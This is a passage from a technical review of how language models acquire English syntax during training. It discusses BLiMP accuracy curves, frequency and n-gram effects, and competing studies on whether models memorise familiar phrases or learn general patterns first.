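| Reflexive binding with a moved phrase | 37.2% | 36.2% | 53.6% | 49.6% |
| "There" with quantifiers | 23.4% | 23.2% | 38.4% | 57.6% |
| Islands in subject clauses | 40.4% | 44.5% | 42.1% | 49.9% |

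When trained on a hundred times as much text, GPT-2 stopped preferring the wrong sentence in pairs testing "only", but its accuracy on "there" with quantifiers did not change. On the binding paradigm, its accuracy rose early in training and then fell. Llama 3 was no longer clearly below chance on any of the four, though two of its scores were almost exactly 50%.

Manna and colleagues describe their OPT model as getting "stuck". The model had the right preference both early and late in training on 34 of the 67 paradigms, went from wrong to right on nine, and was wrong in both periods on 24. By the last few checkpoints, it had the right preference on one of those 24. The model was still less accurate overall than a 5-gram model, and according to the published settings, its learning rate was still rising at the last checkpoint, step 30,800. It might have learned some of the remaining 23 paradigms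 with more training, as GPT-2 did with "only".

### Telling the causes apart

Common word patterns in English can lead a model to prefer the wrong sentence. Manna and colleagues compare the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to", which lacks an object. To choose correctly, a model has to connect "irritating" with the gap at the end. But in a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. From pairs of neighbouring words alone, they calculate a perplexity of 1,351 for the grammatical sentence and 96 for the ungrammatical one.

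Badly matched test items can produce the same curve. A paradigm on verbs without objects compares "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to". The parts that differ have perplexities of 5,112 and 84, which again favours the bad sentence. Manna and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the test, because English doesn't require the bad sentences to have the more common words. They consider the imbalance in the first example real, because words like "about" or "likely" can combine with almost any statement and so are more common in general. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on a linguist's judgement and can't be drawn from the learning curve.

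Several checks can narrow down the cause:

- **Reverse the bias.** BLiMP has a second paradigm with the same two kinds of predicate in which the common kind is correct. The OPT model preferred the right sentences there from early on, as expected if it was following frequency.
- **Divide the pairs.** The OPT model failed on a paradigm about questions that wrongly leave a noun behind, as in "Whose should Tonya wear hats?" When Manna and colleagues tested only singular nouns, it did very well. "Wear hats" sounds fine by itself and "wear hat" does not, so its success probably came from neighbouring words too.
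- **Divide the sentence.** Scoring each part separately shows where the wrong preference arises.
- **Rewrite the items.** If the wrong preference disappears once the words are equally common, the original items were at fault.

Manna and colleagues surveyed the paradigms by hand and excluded those with weak preferences or poor items. Misleading word sequences could account for 12 of the 14 remaining failures, and helpful sequences could account for all 30 of the early successes they judged suitable. They made these judgements knowing how the model had done, and had not yet tested the idea with a bigram model. Still, the survey suggests that word sequences are often the source of both early success and early failure.

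A wrong preference can also persist because the training text lacks relevant examples. Adding a small number of them raised GPT-2's accuracy on eight of its nine worst paradigms.

### Falls after early success

Children who already say "went" sometimes start saying "goed" before returning to "went". Researchers call this course U-shaped and usually explain it by overgeneralization, in which the child extends a regular pattern to words that don't follow it. Choshen and colleagues suggest that either overgeneralization or bias in BLiMP may explain falling accuracy in models.

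The paradigms they inspected suggest a different explanation. In one, a model can get every pair right by preferring "she" or "he" to "herself" or "himself". In another, it only has to prefer "not ever" to phrases like "probably ever". A model that starts out relying on short word sequences would do well on both, partly by luck, and could then do worse as other influences grew stronger.

That account is incomplete, because Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that their ten models' accuracy on the pronoun paradigm was almost always perfect and stable. They also attributed this to word frequency. In a large sample of British web text, for example, "her" is 27 times as common as "herself". It remains unexplained why the tiny GPT-2 stopped benefiting from this shortcut while the other models continued to.

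The most detailed study of a U-shaped curve concerns Chinese. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, an earlier version of their study of Chinese minimal pairs, trained Pythia models of five sizes with three seeds each and tested 705 checkpoints. Average accuracy on at least four phenomena dipped slightly after about 100 million tokens and then rose again. They fitted a formula with a separate term for the dip:

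F(n) = P∞ - (P∞ - P₀)e^(-αn^β) + k × D((n - n₀)/s), where D(x) = -x/(1 + x²)

Here n is the number of tokens, and the first part describes a smooth rise from P₀ to P∞. When k is positive, the last term adds a small bump just before n₀ and a dip just after it. If k is 0, the curve has no dip. Estimating k and its uncertainty would identify U-shaped curves more objectively than judging them by eye.

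To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined one paradigm in the 410-million-parameter model, scoring the subject and the rest of each sentence separately. Translated word for word, the paradigm's pairs contrast "That man will do what?" with "Any man will do what?", which is ungrammatical in Chinese. Within the first million tokens, the model came to prefer "any man" as a subject but had no preference in the rest of the sentence, so accuracy fell. Accuracy recovered at around 100 million tokens, as the model came to prefer the correct subject and then the correct continuation. They conclude that the model learned which phrases are likely before it learned how distant parts of a sentence fit together.

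This explains the fall in that paradigm well, but it may not explain the dips in the averages, which came much later. The fall also differs from the children's case because the model started near chance. Bunzeck and Zarrieß's definition of a U-shaped curve likewise requires only "medium performance" at the start.

To call a fall overgeneralization, researchers would need evidence that:

- the model was right about the exceptions at first, by more than luck or word frequency;
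- its accuracy on the exceptions fell while it was improving on regular cases;
- it preferred the particular errors that the regular pattern would produce, and extended the pattern to invented words;
- the same thing happened with other seeds.

BLiMP cannot provide this evidence for the past tense, because its ungrammatical sentences with irregular verbs use forms like "broken" in place of "broke", never "breaked".

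Manna and colleagues found no paradigm in which models went from preferring the right sentence to preferring the wrong one, but they compared only the average preference over the first 30% of checkpoints with the average over the last 30%. That comparison would usually miss a fall in accuracy from 85% to 60%, or a peak and fall within the first 30%, so their result may not contradict the other studies.

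### Dating a curve that does not simply rise

An accuracy curve that falls and recovers can cross a threshold several times, and one that stays low never crosses it. The table applies three of the usual rules to invented curves.

| Accuracy at checkpoints 1 to 6 | First at 80% | At 80% for good | 90% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped: 60, 82, 64, 45, 70, 88 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Falling: 85, 80, 72, 64, 58, 55 | 1 | Never | 1 |
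| Stuck: 48, 35, 28, 24, 22, 21 | Never | Never | Excluded (final accuracy below 50%) |

Two of the rules assign the earliest date to the paradigm on which the model's accuracy falls steadily. Requiring accuracy to stay above the threshold avoids this, but it also moves the date for the paradigm with the U-shaped curve from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 6, so the date no longer reflects the model's early success.

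Some studies exclude such curves before working out when models learn each structure. Muckatira and colleagues excluded paradigms whose accuracy averaged 70% or more between steps 100 and 300, and those that never reached 80%. This suited their aim of observing the moment of improvement. But it removed paradigms with early success, whether or not that success lasted, so the resulting order covers only structures whose accuracy clearly rose.

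An onset can be dated even when the preference is wrong. Manna and colleagues looked for the checkpoint t that maximises

|average gap after t - average gap up to t|

where the gap is the difference between their perplexity totals for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This measure ignores the direction of the change. On average, it put the change at step 5,542 for the persistently wrong paradigms and at step 7,351 for those that were right from early on, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the nine paradigms that went from wrong to right, the average was step 20,367. A second method of finding change points put that group at step 6,994, so even the order of the groups depends on the method.

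## Word frequencies, remembered phrases and general patterns

In Manna and colleagues' model, short word sequences could explain many of the early successes as well as the early failures. Other researchers have tested this idea by measuring how closely a model's predictions match simple word counts at each stage of training. Two studies from 2026 then compared what models learn from individual phrases with what they learn about whole classes of words, and the results seem to conflict. In one, models did well on familiar phrases before new ones, while in the other, a model distinguished classes of verbs at least as early as it distinguished single verbs.

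### What word counts can and cannot solve

A unigram model predicts words from their frequency alone, so it gives a word the same probability everywhere. It prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches" if "sketch" is the more common word, but then it also prefers "these sketch" to "these sketches". A bigram model takes the previous word into account:

P(sketch | this) = count("this sketch") / count("this")

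"Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches" differ only in the last word. If we ignore the full stop, the count of "this" cancels and the margin is

margin = log [count("this sketch") / count("this sketches")]

Suppose the training text contains "this sketch" 60 times and "this sketches" twice, in sentences like "An artist like this sketches every day". The margin is log 30, or about 3.4. The bigram model gets the pair right without representing singular and plural.

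The same method fails when an attractor comes right before the verb. For "The sisters of Cheryl bake" and "The sisters of Cheryl bakes", the bigram model compares "Cheryl bake" with "Cheryl bakes". If the text contains "Cheryl bake" once (as in "Did Cheryl bake this?") and "Cheryl bakes" 20 times, the margin is log(1/20), or about -3.0, and the model prefers the wrong sentence.

A 4-gram model looks at longer sequences and could take "sisters" into account, but the text probably never contains "sisters of Cheryl bake". When a sequence is missing, n-gram models usually fall back on a shorter one. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, drop the first word of the missing sequence and multiply the estimate for the shorter one by 0.4. In this example, repeating that step would probably leave only "Cheryl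 bake" and "Cheryl bakes", which leads to the same mistake as before. Missing sequences are probably one reason the 5-gram model that Warstadt and colleagues tested did poorly on BLiMP.

### From single words to longer sequences

Neural networks go through a stage of matching unigram counts and then a stage of matching bigram counts. Chang and Bergen found both stages in all four models in their study of word learning: a GPT-2 model, a BERT model, an LSTM that reads forwards and an LSTM that reads in both directions. At each saved step, they measured how far the model's predictions were from the word counts, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

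KL = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

P(w) is the probability of word w according to the counts, and Q(w) is the probability the model gives it. The divergence is 0 if P and Q match exactly.

The models' divergence from the unigram counts fell early in training and then rose again. Their divergence from the bigram counts also fell early, but that drop alone is weak evidence that they were learning the bigram counts, because the two sets of counts resemble each other. The models kept moving towards the bigram counts after they had started to move away from the unigram counts, which is better evidence. Later they moved away from the bigram counts too.

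The word "lollipop" shows how strongly word frequency affects a model's predictions. An untrained model gives every word about the same probability, which corresponds to a surprisal of 14.9 bits. "Lollipop" is rarer than the average word, so a model that has learned only word frequencies is worse at predicting it than an untrained one. In the forward LSTM, the surprisal of "lollipop" rose above its starting level before it fell.

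Chang and Bergen point out that the designs of GPT-2 and BERT do not favour neighbouring words, because both models start training with random codes for word positions. They suggest that the stages come from the task of predicting words. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) also found that models learn a token sooner, and forget it less, if it is frequent or easy to predict from short sequences. Choshen and colleagues had found signs of a similar shift towards longer context by comparing language models with bag-of-words and n-gram models.

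Michaelov and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included the transformers Pythia and GPT-2, as well as Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. They trained 18 models themselves, six for each of three designs, on the same text for 4,000 steps. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities from any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher.

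The test items were more than 110,000 words in natural English sentences, none of which occurred in the training text. For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the model's log-probability for a word from three simple measures:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity

Similarity is how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, as measured by a separate program that represents meanings as lists of numbers. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how strongly the model's predictions follow each measure when the other two are held constant.

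The weights changed in the same order in every model:

- At first the weight of frequency rose sharply, and so did the weight of similarity. The weight of 5-gram probability dropped slightly below zero.
- The weight of frequency then fell while that of 5-gram probability rose.
- After that, the changes slowed and the weights began to settle.

Simple correlations showed a finer order, in which the match with unigrams peaked first, then the match with bigrams, then those with longer sequences in turn. The larger models moved further from the short sequences than the smaller ones did. But even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified, which may help explain why some wrong preferences for sentences with common words last so long.

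When the weight of frequency was at its peak, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability between words, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply, though it stayed at 50% or more. It dropped furthest in the largest Pythia models, which were by then doing better than the small ones on benchmarks.

Even when 98% of the variance in log-probabilities is explained, the remaining 2% could reflect grammar. Log-probabilities vary enormously between common and rare words, but a small difference can decide a minimal pair. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is enough to decide a pair whose words are almost equally common. If only 50% of the variance were explained, that standard deviation would be about 2.1.

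A model can also match n-gram counts without having stored the sequences. Bigrams like "this sketch" are common because singular nouns follow "this", so a model that had learned the general pattern would match the bigram counts fairly well too. Distinguishing stored sequences from a general pattern requires testing the model on phrases it has never processed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar phrases

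Muckatira and colleagues looked for a delay between success on familiar phrases and success on new ones. They took the idea from "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new examples of the same task. Grokking studies divide the examples into a training set and a test set, but a language model trains on running text, so Muckatira and colleagues had to divide the examples afterwards.

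They trained Llama-type models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, using three seeds for the 60-million-parameter model. For each BLiMP pair, they picked out the critical phrase, the shortest stretch that contains both the contrast and the word that decides it. In the pair about Raymond, the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase occurred in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. For each group, they then found the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 80%.

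This method works for only a few of BLiMP's paradigms.

| Requirement | Paradigms left |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| Accuracy averages below 70% at first and later reaches 80% | 21 |
| The critical phrase is shorter than the sentence | 15 |
| At least 100 pairs are exposed | 9 |
| Unexposed pairs reach 80% | 6 |
| Exposed pairs lead by more than chance in at least two runs | 5 |

The counts here come from the study's tables because the counts in its text do not add up. The requirement of 100 exposed pairs removed paradigms whose phrases are long and therefore rare. They include four on determiner-noun agreement with an adjective in between, and two on "only" and on quantifiers that had no exposed pairs.

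The last requirement selects paradigms by their result, so it is fairer to say that five of the six eligible paradigms showed a delay. The requirement before it may have hidden some of the longest delays, because it excluded three paradigms with irregular nouns in which accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. In one of them, it peaked at 79.8%.

The table gives the delay in each of the three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

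| Paradigm | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement, first paradigm | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner-noun agreement, second paradigm | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject-verb agreement, verb changed | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject-verb agreement, subject changed | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
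| "There" with raising verbs | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

Delays of 100 to 900 steps correspond to about 10 to 90 million tokens. Some of the variation between runs is probably noise. With 127 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 points even if the pairs are independent, so a slowly rising curve can easily cross the threshold a few checkpoints early or late.

The smaller and larger models generally showed a delay too. The 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs of most paradigms before the 130-million-parameter model did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a small model has less room to memorise and so must find general patterns sooner. But they trained the largest model at half the learning rate of the others, which could also have slowed it down.

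### What the random splits rule out

Two groups of different sizes might reach 80% at different times by luck. To check this, Muckatira and colleagues divided each paradigm's pairs at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then counted how many random divisions gave a delay at least as long as the real one:

p = (c + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

If c is 0, p is about 0.001. In the five paradigms, 11 of the 14 runs with a measurable delay had p-values of 0.003 or less. Two runs of "there" with raising verbs had p-values of 0.024 and 0.030. The remaining run, from the first determiner-noun paradigm, had a delay of 100 steps and a p-value of 0.087, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

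The test shows that exposed pairs differ from unexposed pairs in something that matters to the model. It doesn't show that the something is exposure to the phrase. Random groups have the same sizes as the real ones, but they contain a mixture of common and rare words, whereas the real division sorts phrases by how common they are. If a phrase occurs on average r times per token, the chance that it occurs at least once in N tokens is about

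1 - e^(-rN)

With 200 million tokens, a phrase that occurs once in 20 million tokens is almost certain to be exposed, while one that occurs once in 2 billion has a chance of less than 10%. Common phrases usually consist of common words, and other phrases give the model far more chances to learn whether a noun is singular or plural if the noun is common. The model might therefore reach 80% on the exposed pairs first even if it remembered none of the phrases.

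The definition of exposure strengthens this doubt. A pair counts as exposed if either its grammatical or its ungrammatical phrase occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model has reached 80%. Yet remembering an ungrammatical phrase, such as "student perform" from "help the student perform", should push the model towards the wrong sentence. For both reasons, the exposed group reflects which phrases are common more than what the model could have remembered at a given step.

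Muckatira and colleagues cite research on fully trained models in which word frequency had only a small effect on grammatical tests. But Michaelov and colleagues found that frequency matters most at the beginning of training, so that result is weak evidence about a model's first 2,000 steps. Comparing exposed and unexposed pairs with equally common words would be a more direct check.

### Changes inside the models during the delay

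Muckatira and colleagues also took four measurements inside the 60-million-parameter models to see whether anything reorganises when accuracy on the unexposed pairs catches up.

They measured the code length (the sum of surprisals, in bits) of each unexposed grammatical phrase. Most of the fall in code length came between step 100 and the step at which the unexposed pairs reached 80%. But the model was quickly getting better at predicting all kinds of text in this period, and they did not measure the ungrammatical phrases for comparison. The fall may therefore reflect general progress rather than learning a grammatical pattern.

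For a measurement closer to grammar, they used the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each word. They subtracted the hidden state at the end of the ungrammatical sentence from the one at the end of the grammatical sentence:

v = h(grammatical) - h(ungrammatical)

A sentence's score is how far its hidden state lies along the direction given by averaging v over the exposed pairs. This score became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences among the unexposed pairs, most clearly for determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement with the verb changed, and "there" with raising verbs. For irregular participles, it separated the sentences easily from early on. For subject-verb agreement with the subject changed, the score stayed near chance, although the model's accuracy on those pairs rose above 80% in two of the three runs. Evidently, a model can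 prefer the grammatical sentences without representing the contrast as a direction of this kind.

The differences v for individual pairs also became more varied. Muckatira and colleagues measured this by the differences' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they spread out. The effective rank was higher after the delay than at step 100 in all five paradigms, so the contrast did not shrink to a single "grammatical" direction shared by all pairs.

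Finally, Muckatira and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier words. The model has 64 separate attention heads. For each one, the researchers measured the attention weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the changed word to the word that decides its form, such as from "sketch" to "this". In the first determiner-noun paradigm, one head's weight rose by 0.81. The largest increases in the other paradigms were between 0.35 and 0.63, mostly in other heads.

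These increases can't directly explain why the model chooses the changed word. A causal model predicts "sketch" at the position of "this", before it has processed "sketch", so attention from "sketch" back to "this" can affect only predictions of later words. Also, "this" comes directly before "sketch", so a head that attends to the previous word would produce the same increase. Such a head is as useful for bigram predictions as for a general rule of agreement.

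### Classes of verbs and single verbs

Jian and Manning tested which of two accounts of how children learn language better describes GPT-2. Some linguists think that children form general categories early and use them to learn new words. Others think that children first store the phrases they hear as examples, or exemplars, and generalise from them gradually. Jian and Manning call these the abstraction-first and exemplar-first accounts.

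Jian and Manning used checkpoints from the Mistral runs, in which Stanford CRFM (2021), a research center, trained five small GPT-2 models with different seeds for 400,000 steps and saved 610 checkpoints of each. They used 450 checkpoints, reported one run in detail and found the same behaviour in three.

They chose verbs that take the same preposition but expect different nouns after it. The noun after "give ... to the" is usually a recipient, and the noun after "walk to the" is usually a place. They compared 35 verbs like "give" with 36 verbs of motion, and 16 verbs like "speak" with 16 like "spray", which both take "with". For each verb, they collected natural sentences up to the word "the" and averaged the model's predictions for the next word:

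P_v(x) = (1/N) Σ P(x | sᵢ)

Here v is the verb, x is a possible next word, and s₁ to s_N are the N sentence beginnings. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every pair of verbs. If the model learns about individual verbs first, "give" and "sell" should move apart before either differs systematically from "walk". If it learns about classes first, each verb should be closer to its own class than to the other as soon as anything changes.

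For the verbs used with "to", the difference between classes emerged about 50 steps before verbs of the same class began to differ, while for the verbs used with "with", both differences emerged at the same time.

Jian and Manning then tracked the probabilities of particular nouns. Those of "public" and "family" rose and fell together across verbs like "give" for longer than across verbs of motion, while those of "airport" and "scene" did so for longer across verbs of motion. They conclude that the model first learned the general kind of noun each class of verb takes, and only later learned the differences between individual verbs.

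They found the same pattern with two syntactic contrasts. In BLiMP's transitivity pairs, predictions after verbs that need an object ("astounded") separated as a group from predictions after verbs that don't ("fallen"). In relative clauses, predictions in sentences with a gap separated from predictions in sentences without one. The difference between categories appeared as soon as the individual pairs began to differ.

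The contrasts started at different times.

| Contrast | Onset in steps | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Before 100 | Less than 50 million |
| Classes of verbs | After 100 | More than 50 million |
| Relative clauses with verbs like "speak" | 950 (median) | 500 million |
| Relative clauses with verbs like "give" | 1,900 (median) | 1 billion |

The token counts assume about half a million tokens per step, the figure Michaelov and colleagues list for these models. Jian and Manning give a batch size of 32. If that means 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the counts would be 16 times smaller, but 32 may be only the part of each batch that one processor handles.

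These onsets fit the shift from short to long sequences. In the transitivity test, the deciding word is the verb directly before the prediction, so bigram counts are enough. In "gave free burritos to the", the verb is several words back, and in a relative clause the model has to use the beginning of the sentence. The two onsets for relative clauses also fit, because verbs like "give" have an object that puts more words before the gap ("The person that they sold the land to"). Jian and Manning note that the order could also have arisen because some of the constructions are more common than others.

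The relative clauses also suggest a limit to how abstract the early learning is. GPT-2 learned the pattern for one class of verbs about 950 steps before the other, whereas a model that learned a single rule for all relative clauses should apply it to both classes at once.

### Memorizers that seem to learn classes first

The order of onsets might come from the training text rather than from how GPT-2 learns. Jian and Manning therefore built a simple learner that only counts how often each word occurs with each verb in a window of ten tokens. It adds 0.5 to every count so that no word has a probability of zero. In this learner, verbs like "give" first diverged from each other by chance, then became similar again as the counts grew. The verb classes separated only after that. Jian and Manning took the contrast with GPT-2 as evidence that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

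Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reply that a learner without any abstraction can show either order. They simulated learners that keep a separate record for each of 71 verbs, so that nothing learned about one verb affects another. The learners estimate the probability of word t after verb v as

P(t | v) = (count(t after v) + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words observed after the verb, V is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 here) and k is the amount added to every count. With a small k, a single observation changes the estimate a lot. With a large k, the estimate moves slowly away from equal probabilities for all words.

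| k | Classes differ first | Single verbs differ first | Tie | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0% | 98-99% | 0% | 1-2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

The learners with k = 1 usually appeared to learn classes first, although they have no classes. In an idealised version without random noise, classes appeared to come first in 85% of runs.

The two onset criteria cause much of this effect, because the test for classes is more sensitive than the test for single verbs. To pass the test for classes, verbs only have to be closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances. For single verbs, the average distance has to reach a fixed level, 0.01 in the simulations. Suppose a learner has moved a fraction α of the way from equal probabilities to each verb's true distribution, and the average divergence is about 0.2α² within a class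 and 0.3α² between classes. At α = 0.1, the divergences are 0.002 and 0.003. Without noise, the test for classes already succeeds, but the distance within a class reaches 0.01 only when α is about 0.22.

This is a serious objection to inferring a bias towards abstraction from the order of onsets. It also undermines the comparison with the counting learner, which used only one value of k, 0.5. Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulated learners were evenly split at that value, although the vocabularies are too different in size for an exact comparison. The evidence from "public" and "airport" has a similar weakness, since two separate records that both often contain "public" would also rise together.

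Houghton and Kapatsinski do not claim that GPT-2 is a memorizer, and their simulations do not show that it is, because the verbs and word distributions are artificial. They also doubt that neural networks can be clearly classified as memorizers or not, because much of what a model learns about "give" is what "give" shares with "sell". A network stores knowledge about single verbs and knowledge shared across verbs in the same parameters, so it may not learn them separately.

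### Whether the two results conflict

The studies by Muckatira and colleagues and by Jian and Manning use the words "specific" and "general" for different things.

| | Muckatira and colleagues | Jian and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| Specific knowledge | Pairs whose phrase occurs in the training text | Differences between verbs of one class |
| General knowledge | Pairs whose phrase does not occur there | Differences between classes |
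| Criterion | 80% accuracy | First measurable difference |
| Tokens per step | About 0.1 million | About 0.5 million |
| Result | Specific first, by about 10 to 90 million tokens | General first or tied, by up to about 26 million tokens |

A model could memorize "this sketch" as a likely phrase without learning how "give" differs from "sell", or vice versa. The time scales also differ, since Muckatira and colleagues' whole run covers only as many tokens as about the first 380 steps of the GPT-2 run and so ends long before GPT-2 begins to distinguish relative clauses.

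The difference in criteria matters most, because a delay at 80% can arise even if the model learns a general pattern from the start. In the invented figures below, a general pattern raises the margin of every pair from step 100 on, and familiarity with the phrase adds a further half of that increase for exposed pairs. The margins of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 2.

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
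|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, unexposed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Average margin, exposed | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy, unexposed | 50% | 58% | 66% | 73% | 79% | 84% |
| Accuracy, exposed | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% | 88% | 93% |

The exposed pairs reach 80% at step 400 and the unexposed pairs at step 600. But both groups start to improve at the same time, and most of the improvement in the exposed pairs comes from the general pattern. "Phrases first" could therefore be an accurate description of when this model becomes reliable, and "classes first" of when it begins to learn.

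The two results are therefore compatible, but neither establishes its stronger interpretation, because word frequency could explain the delay that Muckatira and colleagues found, and the sensitivity of the tests could explain the order that Jian and Manning reported.

### An experiment that could decide

Testing a model on phrases held out of its training can address Houghton and Kapatsinski's objection, because a learner that keeps a separate record for each phrase has no record of a new one. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, ran such a test with an artificial language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E in that order, with a word from category U at the beginning or the end. They trained three very small transformers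 on half of the 100,000 possible sequences from A to E.

An artificial language makes it possible to calculate how well a model can do without memorising. A model that knows nothing gives each of the six words a probability of 1/60, so a sentence has a surprisal of

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sequences were in the training set, needs one bit for the position of the U word and has ten equally likely words for each place:

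1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

A surprisal below 20.93 bits on the training sentences must come from remembering particular sequences.

Early in training, all three models' surprisal fell towards 20.93 bits on both familiar and new sequences. The smallest model stayed near that level on both. The larger two later fell below it on familiar sequences but got worse on new ones. By the end, the largest model gave almost every familiar sentence a higher probability than almost every new one. These models learned general patterns first, and later memorised particular sequences, which partly displaced those patterns.

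The artificial language makes this result more likely, though. All words in a category are equally common and fully interchangeable, and no sequence occurs more often than another, so remembering individual sequences helps a model little at the start. In English, a few phrases occur thousands of times and most occur rarely or never, so memorising the common ones could help immediately. The later memorising may also not happen in large language models, since Wang and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 128 passes through the same sentences, while Pythia processes most of its text only once.

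A decisive experiment would apply their control over the training text to ordinary English. Researchers could choose several hundred phrases like "this sketch" and divide them at random into two sets. They would train one group of models on text without the first set and another group on text without the second, replacing each deleted sentence with another that contains the same noun. Every phrase would be familiar to one group and new to the other, with the frequency of its words unchanged. The researchers would need to train each group with several random seeds and save a checkpoint every few steps, at least for the first few hundred million tokens.

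The curves for the same phrase in the two groups would separate the explanations:

- If the models remember phrases first, the margin should rise earlier in the group whose text contains the phrase, and only after the phrase has occurred.
- If they learn general patterns first, the margins should start to rise together and separate later, if at all.
- If word frequency caused the delay in Muckatira and colleagues' study, the delay should disappear, because the words would be equally common in both groups.

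Measuring the divergences between verbs at the same checkpoints would show how Jian and Manning's onsets relate to these dates. The answer might also differ between structures. A model could learn "this sketch" as a phrase but still need a general pattern for a verb after an attractor, where the exact word sequence is almost always new.

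## How the training text changes the timing

Models sometimes learn common structures before rare ones, as one would expect. But common structures also tend to be simple, so this pattern alone doesn't show that frequency determines when a model learns a structure. To separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity, researchers have to change how often a structure occurs in the training text without changing the structure itself. Several groups have done this, but most tested only the trained model, so their results are indirect evidence about timing.

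### Frequency and complexity

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares two filler-gap dependencies in Pythia. In a sample of English web text, embedded questions ("I know what Mary bought") are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts ("What Mary bought was a book"). The study copied parts of the model's internal state from one sentence into another and measured how much this changed the odds of the next word. The effect was close to its final size by step 4,000 (about 8 billion tokens) for embedded questions, but still short of it at step 10,000 (21 billion tokens) for pseudo-clefts.

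The simplest account of such a delay is that a model needs a fixed number of examples, R. If a structure occurs r times per token, the model learns it after

t = R / r

tokens. A structure that is 15 times rarer would then take 15 times as long, which here means about 60,000 steps. The result fits this prediction, but it also fits a much shorter delay. A shorter one would even be likely, because the study found that the two structures end up sharing a mechanism, so practice on one should help with the other.

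Complexity could explain the delay too. In a pseudo-cleft, the clause with the gap is itself the subject of a larger sentence. A comparison of two structures cannot separate these explanations, and adding more structures helps less than one might hope. If frequency and complexity have a correlation of r across structures, a regression that includes both estimates each effect with a variance that is larger by a factor of

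1 / (1 - r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, a researcher would need about 5.3 times as many structures to get the same precision as with no correlation. English may not have enough suitable structures, and the regression could still leave out a third cause, such as how common the words in each structure are.

A construction's frequency is also hard to measure. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that models differ in how well they learn "let alone" and "much less", which have similar meanings. In 100 million words of training text, "much less" occurs 765 times and "let alone" 439 times. But some of the 765 are presumably ordinary comparisons, like "much less sugar", so we can't tell from the counts which construction the models had more chances to learn.

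An intervention avoids these problems by training two models on texts that differ only in how many examples of a structure they contain. The structure's complexity and the test sentences are then the same for both models.

### Adding examples of a structure

Renduchintala and Bhatia ran such an intervention in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of web text for 20 epochs and picked the nine BLiMP paradigms on which it scored below 50%. For each paradigm, they had another language model write documents in many genres, from news to poetry, each containing a sentence with the target structure. They replaced 1% of the training text with these documents and trained a new GPT-2. The added million tokens contained only about 3,000 target sentences. They also tried smaller proportions of these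 documents, and trained a control model on text that included 1% untargeted synthetic documents.

| Paradigm | No added text | Untargeted, 1% | Targeted, 0.01% | Targeted, 0.1% | Targeted, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of "only" with "ever" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 41.9% | 31.0% | 69.4% |
| "There" with quantifiers | 23.4% | 12.6% | 13.2% | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| Wh-word or "that", distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 26.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
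| "Ever" in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 38.1% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Reflexive binding with a moved phrase | 37.2% | 44.7% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| Islands in subject clauses | 40.4% | 31.3% | 40.5% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| Noun left behind, echo question | 45.3% | 44.6% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 63.2% |
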